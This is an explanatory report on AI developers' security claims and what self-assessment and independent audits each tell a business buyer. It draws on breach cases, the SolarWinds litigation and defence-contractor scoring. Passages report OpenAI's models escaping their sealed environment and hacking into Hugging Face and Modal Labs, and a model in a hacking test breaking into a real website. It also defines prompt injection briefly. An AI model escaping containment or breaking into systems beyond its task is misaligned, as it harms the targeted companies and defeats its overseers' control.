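# Self-assessment and independent audit of AI developers' security claims, and what each gives a business buyer

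## What AI developers claim about security, and who can check it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build AI models and sell other businesses access to them, mostly over the internet. The buyer sends text, documents or code to the developer's computers and receives the model's answer. This material includes some of the buyer's own information, and often some of its customers'. The buyer cannot inspect the data centre, so it has to decide how far to believe what others tell it about what happens there.

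Most of what a buyer is told about an AI developer's security comes from the developer. A security claim is any statement by a developer that it protects data, models, systems or users, for instance that it encrypts stored files or deletes conversations after thirty days. Developers publish these claims on security pages, which may be blog posts, ordinary web pages or online "trust centres". Outsiders check some of the claims. Buyers want assurance, meaning justified confidence in a claim that they cannot check alone.

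### What there is to protect

The word "security" covers at least four things at an AI developer, and a developer can protect one of them well while neglecting another.

Customer data is the one most buyers think of. It includes prompts (the text people type in), uploaded files and the model's answers, along with names, billing records and passwords. In October 2026 criminals twice broke into Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that they took billing information and login credentials the first time. The second time they came in through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and reached datasets too. Notion, a maker of workplace software, used Fireworks as a supplier, so its users' data was exposed too, though many of those affected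 had presumably never heard of Fireworks. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers got chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

The security firm Dragos tested for leaks of this kind between July and November 2026 by sending widely used AI services roughly two million prompts containing unique web addresses and decoy login credentials. Outsiders later opened the addresses and used the credentials, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, a newsletter summary by BagheeraAltered (2026).

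A developer also has secrets of its own, including research results, signing keys and model weights. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the most valuable, because whoever copies them has the model. When attackers tampered with TanStack, a set of open-source programming tools, the attack affected the keys OpenAI uses to prove that its apps are genuine. OpenAI said customers' passwords were not affected. A rival can also copy much of what a model does without stealing the weights, by asking it large numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to catch Chinese competitors doing this, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with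 Microsoft.

Developers also make claims about how well the product itself resists attack. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or a web page so that a model that reads the text follows them instead of the user's. This can work even if the developer's servers are very secure, because reading such text is part of the model's normal use.

The last item is the conduct of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by running programs, opening websites and logging into accounts. A developer's own agent can carry out a break-in. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after escaping the sealed environment that should have contained them. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs, another technology company, said the agent had reached it too. A separate case was more of a mistake.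 Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking skills, gave an OpenAI model a practice target with an invented name. OpenAI said that the name happened to match a real website, the test environment had an internet connection it should not have had, and the model broke into the real site.

### Why a safety audit is not a security audit

Some people would call those agent incidents "safety" problems and others would call them "security" problems. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) separate the two by intent. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks.

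Their example is a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver can recompute it to catch accidental errors. But a forger can change the message and compute a new checksum to match, so to prevent forgery the sender and receiver need a code that depends on a secret key. An AI system can likewise perform well without being secure, or the reverse. A self-driving car may drive well but be open to remote hacking, while a medical AI may protect patients' records but give biased advice.

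In practice, safety and security overlap. A hijacked car can crash, so a security failure can become a safety failure. The break-in by the model in Irregular's test involved no intent to harm, so under the intent rule it was a safety failure, though the website's owner would surely call it a hack. Experts also disagree about whether misuse belongs under safety or security. Lin and colleagues count it as a security matter when an attacker tricks a model into writing malicious code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, defines safety broadly enough to include deliberate misuse by users, and reserves "security" for protecting the system, its surroundings and its data. A buyer who sees either word on an audit report therefore still has to ask what the auditor examined.

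SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that by 31 December 2026 each will set up an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledge is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A developer could perhaps satisfy it with an audit that checks whether its model helps people build weapons but not how the company stores a customer's payroll records.

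### Who does the checking

In a self-assessment, a developer judges its own security. When thieves stole data from Mixpanel, one of OpenAI's suppliers, OpenAI told customers that their prompts and the model's responses were unaffected and that nobody had got into its own systems. OpenAI was in a better position than anyone to know this, but its customers had only its word as evidence.

Customers can review a supplier's security themselves. OpenAI, which is also a customer of other companies, expanded its security audits of its suppliers and raised its requirements for them after the Mixpanel breach, SecurityBrief UK reported.

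In an independent audit, a party outside the developer examines evidence the public cannot see and judges it against stated criteria. An audit's scope is the products, systems, criteria and dates it covers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, including the company's methods and test results. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence an audit gives. Because it was a safety audit, a customer worried about stolen files would learn little from it.

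Some other terms are easy to confuse with "audit":

- **Attestation** is an auditor's signed opinion on a statement by the company's management. In a SOC 2 report, the usual American report on a service provider's controls, managers describe their controls and the auditor gives an opinion on the description.
- **Certification** is a body's decision that an organisation or product meets a standard, recorded in a certificate. A company can get one for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security.
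- **Accreditation** is a check on the checker, a formal recognition that an auditor or certification body is competent and impartial. Before some high-risk products go on sale in the European Union, an accredited "notified body" has to review the design and run tests.
- **Evaluation** is any activity that measures or analyses a system, whether or not a verdict follows. Irregular's hacking exercise was one. A good score in such an exercise says nothing about whether the developer cancels the passwords of staff who leave.

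### One purchase, from request to renewal

A hypothetical payroll company with 200 employees wants an AI agent that reads clients' emails, looks up pay records and drafts replies.

The head of customer service asks for the product, and the security officer lists what could go wrong. Salaries and bank details will pass through the developer's computers. Prompt injection matters because strangers can email the agent, which will have a login to the pay records. Theft of the model weights matters little to this buyer, since the developer would bear most of the loss. The officer then reads the developer's security page, which is a self-assessment written for a general audience.

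Next the buyer sends a security questionnaire, a list of questions that the developer answers about itself, such as who can read the buyer's prompts, how long the developer keeps them, and which other companies handle them. The last question is the one that would have mattered to Notion's customers. The answers are still self-assessment, but they concern this buyer's case, and somebody at the developer has put them in writing.

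The buyer usually receives independent evidence during document review, as a SOC 2 report, an ISO certificate or a summary from hired testers who tried to break in. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, advises executives to ask who did the work, how qualified they were and which of the developer's safeguards it covered. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, but the questions are good. A report on the developer's chat product may be of little use to the payroll company, which is buying the agent. The security officer can also run a small evaluation by opening a trial account and sending the agent malicious test emails.

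A contract can turn some of a developer's security claims into promises, for instance to delete data on a fixed schedule or to report a breach within a set number of hours. It also gives the buyer some recourse if those claims turn out to be false, but signing it adds no evidence about the developer's security.

Buyers continue to get evidence about a developer's security after they sign a contract and start using the service, sometimes from other customers. In February 2026, OpenAI's service stopped recording some entries in its API audit logs, which business customers use to see who did what in their accounts. OpenAI had no alarm for a drop in logging and learned of the problem from a customer's report. Engineers traced the fault to one missing setting and fixed it within about two and a half hours of opening the incident. A buyer could not have learned about this failure from the previous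 year's review documents.

At renewal a year later, the security officer asks for new reports, compares their scope with the old ones and reviews the incidents since. The product has probably changed a lot by then. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading "within days or weeks", so an annual review may leave long periods uncovered.

### Grading one's own homework

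Critics say the payroll company should give little weight to the developer's own account. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded a non-profit institute called AVERI on the idea that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", as Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage and colleagues argue mainly that developers do not fully understand the risks their systems pose to the outside world, and that they judge whether a product is ready while racing competitors to release it. Self-assessment also puts careful developers at a disadvantage in the market, because careless ones can publish much the same claims without paying for the same precautions.

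A commentary in Fortune (2026) draws a comparison with older industries, where Boeing does not decide alone whether its aircraft are fit to fly, drug companies do not approve their own trials, and public companies do not sign off their own accounts. The Boeing comparison is weaker than it seems, because Brundage and colleagues recount that the American regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, an aircraft whose two crashes killed 346 people. The case is a strong warning about self-assessment, but it also means that formally having an outside regulator was not enough.

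Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) presents the developers' side. It argues that internal teams know their systems deeply, and that outside assessment can complement their work but does not replace it. It also says that repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and that few organisations can do it well. Independent experts support parts of this argument. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Audits can also be narrow. Brundage and colleagues find that conventional checks such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are mature, but that the protection of model weights and resistance to AI-specific attacks get much less outside scrutiny.

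But developers cause part of the problem themselves. Some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and often share one connection with a cap on its use, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. A developer that limits testers' access has weak grounds for complaining that their tests are shallow. More access would not, however, fix the shortage of qualified people.

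Everyone quoted here has a stake in the question. AVERI exists to promote audits, Schellman sells them, and the Forum's members would have to undergo them. Their positions are closer than the slogan about homework suggests, because Brundage and colleagues also want audits alongside internal checks and accept that audits will always cost something. They also describe a kind of self-assessment that works tolerably well. Under the European Union's CE marking rules, many manufacturers may declare their own products compliant, but they must test against agreed standards, keep the technical records and accept legal responsibility if the product proves unsafe. A blog post about security usually comes with much less testing, documentation and legal responsibility.

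## What a developer's own security page tells a buyer

The payroll company's security officer began with the developer's security page, which is free and takes perhaps ten minutes to read. Companies write these pages partly to win sales, which affects what they include.

### How companies write security pages

AI developers do not publish the drafts of their security pages or the arguments over them. The best public record of how such a page was written concerns SolarWinds, which makes network management software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds over its security page and quoted the company's internal documents. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) gives only the SEC's side, and the SEC later dropped the case, so much of the story is allegation.

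SolarWinds seems to have created its security page to avoid losing sales. An internal presentation from August 2017, which the SEC attributes to the new security chief, Timothy Brown, noted that customers were asking about security in questionnaires and warned, "Without appropriate answers we will lose business." SolarWinds had already lost one renewal because it checked its code with free tools that missed some flaws. A month later Brown complained that the company was losing time and customers because it had no legally approved answers. Late that year SolarWinds put a "Security Statement" on its website, and staff sent customers the link as part of the official reply to their questionnaires. A buyer who reads a security page, sends a questionnaire and gets the link back may think they have two pieces of evidence when they have only one.

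One employee who saw a draft of SolarWinds' Security Statement called it "aspirational", and the SEC alleged that in January 2018 managers complained that the company did not do some of the things it described. Company documents named Brown as the Statement's "owner" or "approver". The SEC said he was mainly responsible for creating it, but *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*, by attorneys at the law firm Morrison Foerster, says he did not draft it. Both accounts could be right if someone else wrote the text and Brown approved it, which would be an ordinary way to produce such a document.

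Outsiders can see only an AI developer's finished security pages, but these show some of what the company chooses to include. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page opened with a commitment to protect data, models and products. Most of the detail after that concerned customer data, and the page didn't cover how OpenAI guards its model weights. It also omitted the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models, so a buyer who read only that page would not learn of it. Willing (2026) reports in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* that the break-in led OpenAI to pause part of its training for two weeks while it hardened its research systems. OpenAI did disclose the break-in elsewhere, and few companies in any industry list their accidents on a page meant for customers.

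OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, where customers can download documents, displays the names of buyers such as Morgan Stanley and PwC. A large bank presumably examined OpenAI closely before signing, so the names offer some reassurance. But a visitor cannot see what the bank found or what special terms it negotiated.

Even a truthful page can mislead someone who is buying a different product. Anthropic's help article on how it protects personal data covers only consumer plans such as Claude Free and Pro, and a separate article lists the certificates for its business products. If the payroll company's officer found the first article through a search engine, the officer would be reading about a service the company is not buying.

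### Sorting the sentences

Some sentences on these pages state facts that someone with the right access could check. Others describe a practice without saying how much of it the company does, so almost any amount would make them true. The rest state aims. The table sorts sentences from the OpenAI and Anthropic pages above and from three more: OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*; Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, a 2025 post on how the company guards its model weights; and *Security*, from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool.

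| Developer | Wording | Kind | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "AES-256 encryption at rest and TLS 1.2 or higher in transit" | Fact | A connection test for TLS; storage settings for AES |
| OpenAI | "We don't train our models on your organization's data by default." | Fact | Records of what went into training runs |
| Anthropic | "two-party authorization for model weight access" | Fact | One engineer trying, under supervision, to get access alone |
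| Cursor | "at-least-annual penetration testing by reputable third parties" | Fact, except "reputable" | Dated summaries that name the testers |
| Anthropic | "Regular security assessments" | Practice without measure | Dates, scope and findings of the last few |
| Anthropic | "Strict password policies" | Practice without measure | The policy, and a sample of accounts |
| OpenAI | "infrastructure undergoes regular audits" | Practice without measure | The reports, with their dates |
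| OpenAI | "committed to protecting our customer and user data" | Aim | None; a buyer can ask for budgets and deadlines |
| Cursor | "Keeping your source code and developer environment secure is important to us." | Aim | None |

A buyer can check only some of these claims. TLS is the usual method of scrambling data as it crosses the internet, and the buyer's engineer can test it in a few minutes by trying to connect with an outdated version and seeing whether OpenAI's server refuses. AES-256 scrambles stored data, and only someone who can look inside OpenAI's systems can confirm that it is in use. The claim about training is even harder to check, because an auditor would have to trace which text, out of an enormous amount, went into a model.

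A number can make a security claim look easier to check than it is. Anthropic reports "more than 100 different security controls" around its model weights, but a buyer can learn little from the figure, since a hundred weak controls may protect less than ten strong ones. A more interesting control on the same page limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The weights are a very large file, so a low enough limit gives defenders time to notice a theft. If the file were one terabyte, for illustration, a thief would need under three hours to copy it at 100 megabytes a second and more than eleven days at one megabyte a second. Anthropic does not publish the limit and calls the control "preliminary". An auditor could test it by trying to copy out a dummy file of the same size undetected.

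A few sentences fit none of the groups well. For example, OpenAI promises that a business customer's data "always remains confidential". No evidence could confirm "always", though a single leak would refute it. But the thieves who stole data from OpenAI's supplier Mixpanel did not get prompts, so whether that theft broke the promise depends on what counts as the customer's data.

Some wording also makes it unclear who did the checking. OpenAI writes that its business products "have been evaluated by" STAR, a registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The badge on the same page reads "STAR Level One Self-Assessment", a level at which the company fills in the answers itself. OpenAI lists it under "Our accreditations" with a SOC 2 attestation and several ISO certificates, none of which is an accreditation in the strict sense. On its business page, OpenAI writes that its practices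 "align with" SOC 2 and the ISO standards. This understates what OpenAI has, since it does hold certificates, but any company can say it aligns with a standard when nobody has checked.

### Why careful companies publish, and when that helps buyers

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad (the lemons) and buyers do not. The same reasoning applies fairly directly to AI services. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound service costs $100 per user to run and is worth $120 to a buyer, while an unsound one costs $50 and is worth $60. If 60% of suppliers are sound and buyers cannot tell which, an average service is worth 0.6 × $120 + 0.4 × $60 = $96. Buyers will pay no more than that, so a sound supplier loses at least $4 on every user. Sound suppliers then leave the market or cut their security budgets, and buyers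 are left with services worth $60.

Sound suppliers would like to escape this by proving that they are sound. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out what happens if they can, an analysis now called the unravelling argument. Suppose four suppliers have true security scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20. If nobody publishes a score, buyers assume the average, 50, so the supplier with 80 gains by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the supplier with 60 publishes too, and then the one with 40. Only the worst supplier stays silent, and buyers can infer that its score is low, even though nobody was required to disclose.

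The argument depends on several conditions, and most of them are poorly met for AI developers. If all of them were met, buyers could rely on voluntary security pages and treat any gap as bad news.

The most important condition is that sellers can stay silent but cannot lie. A supplier with a score of 20 must not be able to publish an 80. For most sentences in the table, nothing prevents a supplier from lying, at least in the short run. Vague wording also makes lying unnecessary, since a company that assesses its security every three years and one that does so every month can both call their assessments "regular".

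Sellers also have to know their own score, which OpenAI did not quite do when its audit logs failed unnoticed.

Buyers need to notice what a security page leaves out and understand what the omission means. Each developer picks its own headings, so a reader of OpenAI's page will only notice that model weights are missing if they think to look for them. A developer may also have a good reason to leave something out, since publishing some details would help attackers. If Anthropic published its exact limit on outgoing data, for example, it would help thieves plan.

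The argument works better for certificates, which a third party issues and a buyer can ask to see. The June 2026 version of Cursor's *Security* offered a SOC 2 report, and by August the company had added two ISO certificates and an AIUC-1 certificate. This looks a bit like unravelling, where a company publishes each new credential once it has it, but the example covers only one company over one summer.

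### How far a good page should move a buyer

A buyer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change their belief that a supplier is sound. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often sound suppliers produce it than unsound ones do.

Let 60% of suppliers be sound, as before. Suppose 95% of the sound ones post a good security page, and so do 85% of the unsound ones, because a page is cheap to write. Among 100 suppliers, that gives 57 sound suppliers with a good page and 34 unsound ones with a good page. The chance that a supplier with a good page is sound is

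P(sound | good page) = (0.95 × 0.60) / (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.40) = 0.57 / 0.91 ≈ 63%.

The page raises the buyer's belief that the supplier is sound by about three points, from 60% to about 63%. The lack of a good page would lower it to 33%, because only three of the nine suppliers without one are sound. This is the effect described by the unravelling argument, but it only helps the buyer with the few suppliers who do not write a page.

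Now suppose the buyer skips the page and looks at an audit that 90% of sound suppliers pass and 20% of unsound ones pass. Then 54 sound suppliers and 8 unsound ones hold a pass, and

P(sound | pass) = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08) = 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 87%.

An audit is not worth this much merely because an outsider did it. If a lax auditor passes 90% of sound suppliers and 80% of unsound ones, 54 sound suppliers and 32 unsound ones pass, and

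P(sound | pass) = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.32) = 0.54 / 0.86 ≈ 63%.

The lax audit was worth almost exactly as much as the free page because the ratio of the two pass rates is nearly the same, about 1.12 for the page (95 to 85) and 1.125 for the lax audit (90 to 80). The ratio for the strict audit is 4.5 (90 to 20).

In the lemons example, a sound supplier needs to charge $100 per user to survive, and buyers will pay that only if they are at least two-thirds sure that the supplier is sound. On the same figures as above, a good page leaves buyers 63% sure and willing to pay about $98, so the sound supplier still loses money. The strict audit makes them 87% sure and willing to pay about $112, so the sound supplier can stay in business and spend up to $12 per user on the audit.

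Real rates for AI developers would be hard to find, because someone would first have to establish which developers are sound. *Securing the Future of AI* (Bharathan, 2025) illustrates the problem. It compares Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI using public attestations, technical documents and model cards, which are developers' descriptions of their own models. The paper calls this a "comparative audit", although an audit needs evidence the public cannot see. It judged all three companies favorably, finding that Google had mature, enterprise-grade security, Anthropic led on safety controls specific to AI, and OpenAI balanced innovation with robust practices. All three may deserve this, but anyone working from documents the companies chose to publish would have had trouble reaching a different verdict.

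The 85% in the example would also be lower if unsound suppliers feared being sued over a false page. Fewer of them would post one, so having a page would be stronger evidence of sound security.

### SEC v. SolarWinds

The SolarWinds case was the most closely watched American test of that fear. In 2020 hackers, whom most observers link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, inserted malicious code into an update of Orion, the company's main product. Thousands of customers installed the update, which could let the hackers into their systems. SolarWinds discovered the attack and told investors about it in December 2020.

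In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown for fraud, its first cybersecurity case against an individual security chief. Part of the case concerned the Security Statement, which had been on the company's website since before it went public in October 2018. In the Statement, SolarWinds claimed to follow a cybersecurity framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and to have secure software development, network monitoring, strong passwords and tight access controls. The SEC alleged that internal documents contradicted all of these claims. For example, the Statement listed penetration testing as standard practice, but a review by Brown in December 2017 recorded no penetration testing of the company's external sites or internal security.

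Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case against SolarWinds on 18 July 2024, according to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025). He rejected the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts because their statements were "corporate puffery", sales talk too vague for anyone to rely on. He also rejected the claims about how SolarWinds disclosed the attack, because they depended on hindsight, and the claim that weak cybersecurity was a failure of accounting controls.

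Engelmayer let one of the SEC's claims proceed, over what the Security Statement said about access controls and passwords. SolarWinds had addressed the Statement to customers, but anyone could read it, so it was part of the "total mix of information" the company gave the public. Engelmayer did not find the Statement false, because at that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct, if proven, would break the law.

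By April 2025 the SEC had conceded, in a list of facts agreed with the defendants, that SolarWinds did carry out the disputed practices during the relevant period, including role-based access, password rules and penetration testing. SolarWinds called this "a remarkable change of tune", according to MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025), and asked for judgment without a trial. The concession does not necessarily contradict Brown's review of December 2017, because the SEC's case covered a later period. A statement that was aspirational when SolarWinds published it may have become true by then.

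In July 2025 the two sides told the court they had settled in principle, but they never completed the settlement. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the whole case "with prejudice", meaning it cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC's short notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), describes this as an exercise of its discretion that did not necessarily reflect its view of any other case. Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds* reports that SolarWinds and Brown agreed in return not to claim their legal fees. Lawyers disagree somewhat about why the SEC dropped the case. Tannenbaum and Rudawski see a change of priorities under a new administration. Morrison Foerster stresses that the remaining claim was hard to prove, because SolarWinds wrote the Statement for customers almost a year before it had any public investors to deceive.

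So no court ever decided whether the Security Statement was false. The 2024 ruling is still useful to a buyer because Engelmayer sorted the company's statements much as the table above does. Aims and boasts carried no legal risk, while specific sentences about passwords and access exposed the company to more than two years of litigation. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer "regular" to "monthly", even when "monthly" is true.

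### Consumer law and the contract

Securities law protects investors, so the payroll company could not have used the SEC's claim even if it had succeeded. Consumer-protection law comes closer to protecting a buyer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that would probably mislead a reasonable customer on a point that matters to the purchase, without having to show that anyone meant to deceive. In 2020 the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption, which would have kept even Zoom from listening, when Zoom held keys that could unlock customers' meetings. Zoom settled without paying a fine, but it had to accept a security programme with regular independent assessments.

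Customers cannot sue under the FTC's statute, but they can often sue under state consumer laws. Tannenbaum and Rudawski note that such class actions are frequent once a breach becomes public. Many state laws cover only people who buy for personal or household use, so a business may have to rely on its contract instead.

Contracts often include a clause that replaces everything the seller said earlier, which can include the security page. The buyer can then rely only on what the contract itself promises. In the security terms that OpenAI (2024) attached to its services agreement, the phrase "maintains industry best practices" appears twelve times. Some of the promises under that phrase are firmer than those on the website. The site mentions "regular audits", while the contract commits OpenAI to penetration tests at least once a year and a summary of the results on request. The contract is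 weaker on encryption, promising only "strong encryption algorithms" where the site specifies AES-256. A buyer who cares about the exact method would have to get it written into the contract.

Contract terms are also harder to change than web pages, which Anthropic can rewrite at any time. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, the part of its customer contract that covers personal data, allows the company to amend the terms on reasonable notice where changes in data-protection law require it.

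### What security pages do well

A developer's security page can describe a new feature before an audit covers it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a system that watches for misuse across several conversations without letting its staff read customers' data, and it planned to start offering the system in September. OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers the year to 30 June 2026, so it cannot include the new system. For some months, buyers will have only OpenAI's own description and the white paper it promised.

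Security pages also cover subjects that the usual audits mostly leave out, such as the protection of model weights. Anthropic's post on limiting outgoing data, for example, contains information that a buyer would struggle to find in a standard report. Anthropic acknowledges in the post that it still has work to do, including on better defences against sophisticated insiders, and writes in the longer report behind it that its first version "will almost certainly not be perfect". A careless supplier would be less likely to volunteer such admissions, so they are better evidence of care than praise is.

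A specific public statement also gives critics a standard to judge the company against, which a general promise to take security seriously does not. Anthropic's safety policy names the attackers its security should withstand, including corporate spies, and excludes sophisticated insiders. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, an outsider's post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company probably falls short of that standard. The critic may be wrong, since they, like a buyer, cannot see the company's defences.

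This only works while the statement stays up. A developer can quickly delete an awkward sentence, so the payroll company's officer would do well to save a dated copy of the page on the day the contract is signed.

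## Whether outside checks find more than self-assessment does

In the invented figures above, a buyer learned much more from a strict audit than from a security page. Cases where a supplier and an outsider judged the same security help show whether this is true of real outside checks. One of the clearest comes from American defence contracting, where the government requires suppliers to express their self-assessment as a number.

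### A score of 104 and a score of minus 142

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company, had army and air force contracts that required it to follow NIST SP 800-171, a standard with 110 requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. Suppliers report a score to the Defense Department. They start with 110 points and lose five, three or one for each unmet requirement, depending on how much harm the gap could do. The possible deductions total 313, so the lowest score is −203.

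In January 2021 MORSECORP reported a score of 104, which amounts to admitting gaps worth six points. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142, which means gaps worth 252 points. Both scores come from the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, which announced a settlement in March 2025. Foley & Lardner (2025), a law firm, adds that the outside assessment found 78% of the requirements unmet, or about 86 of the 110. A requirement is worth a little under three points on average, so 86 failures would lower the score by about 245 points, fairly close to the 252 implied by the consultant's score.

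Ordinary mistakes could hardly explain the 246-point gap between MORSECORP's two scores. A supplier that answered one question in twenty wrongly, always in its own favour, would inflate its score by about 16 points. The company's security could have changed in the eighteen months between the scores, but MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the standard at any time from January 2018 to February 2023. It also admitted that until January 2021, the month it reported the score of 104, it lacked a consolidated written plan for each of its systems, describing where the system ended and what it connected to. Without such a plan, even an honest company would have trouble answering many of the 110 questions.

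The outside check found far more than the self-assessment had, but the customer did not benefit for almost a year. The consultant reported to MORSECORP, which left its self-assessed score of 104 in the Department's database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. According to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), MORSECORP's settlement was the first of its kind based on a supplier's failure to correct its own score after an outsider gave it a lower one. A buyer who asks whether anyone outside has assessed a supplier should therefore also ask to see every recent result, including those the supplier did not plan to show.

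Foley & Lardner also point out that the settlement does not indicate any breach. The score of −142 reflects missing safeguards, and MORSECORP may have been lucky.

We can't tell from cases like this one how often suppliers overstate their security. These cases come to light because an insider complains or an investigator finds a gap, and nobody sues a supplier whose own score matches the outside one. MORSECORP's settlement, for example, resolved a lawsuit by a whistleblower, who received $851,000. Some settlements also leave the facts in dispute. According to Alston & Bird, another law firm, the health insurer Centene and its subsidiary Health Net settled similar allegations for $11.25 million in February 2025 while denying them.

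The Defense Department could work out the share, since it holds suppliers' own scores and sends government assessors to some suppliers. The average gap between the suppliers' scores and the assessors' scores would be a fair estimate for all suppliers if the department chose which ones to assess at random, but it would be too large if the department chose those it already suspected.

### The Pentagon's retreat to self-assessment

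The Department had planned to rely less on suppliers' own scores. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, it began requiring self-assessments in new contracts in November 2025. Outside assessors were to start checking suppliers of more sensitive work a year later. On 13 July 2026 the Department suspended that second phase and gave a task force 60 days to recommend "realistic, scalable security measures", according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026).

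The self-assessments continue. The Department of War asks suppliers with the least sensitive information to check themselves against 15 requirements every year. Those with more sensitive information check themselves against all 110 every three years and must affirm each year that they still comply. A supplier that finds certain gaps has 180 days to close them, then assesses the repairs itself. Some government-led assessments also continue.

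The Department's stated reasons for the pause were speed, lower barriers for small businesses and less bureaucracy, which have little to do with whether suppliers score themselves accurately. Two months before the suspension, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cited experts who said the programme had only about 100 third-party assessors and needed thousands. The pause is evidence that outside checks are hard to provide at that scale, but it doesn't show whether they are more accurate than self-assessment.

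Many suppliers seem to want the outside check anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey in which most respondents already had the certificate or were still working towards it. Redspin, the security firm behind the survey, sells CMMC assessments, so the respondents may be keener on certification than most suppliers.

### Questionnaires and the evidence behind them

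MORSECORP's score was in effect a security questionnaire with 110 questions, and the payroll company's questionnaire works the same way. The government has a much stronger remedy than a private buyer, which usually has only its contract. Anyone who knowingly makes false claims for government money can face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, but that did not stop MORSECORP from leaving a wrong score in place.

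Answers can also depend on whether the buyer asks about confidence or evidence. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reports on two surveys of defence suppliers, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. More suppliers felt confident that they complied with CMMC, but their ability to prove it lagged. This is weaker evidence than a consultant's inspection, because the surveys rely on self-reporting and both firms sell security products or services to such suppliers. Still, it suggests that the payroll company could improve its questionnaire at little cost by asking "Which record would show this, and when did you last update it?" after each important question. A supplier that has never tested its backups would then have to leave the space blank or invent a record, which is more serious than falsely ticking "yes".

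### OpenAI's rating of its own model

AI developers also rate themselves, sometimes with alarming results. OpenAI judges how dangerous its models are under its own Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

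On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities for Astra, a model it was still developing. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra also did well on that test, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. OpenAI then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system under expert supervision, and it broke into both.

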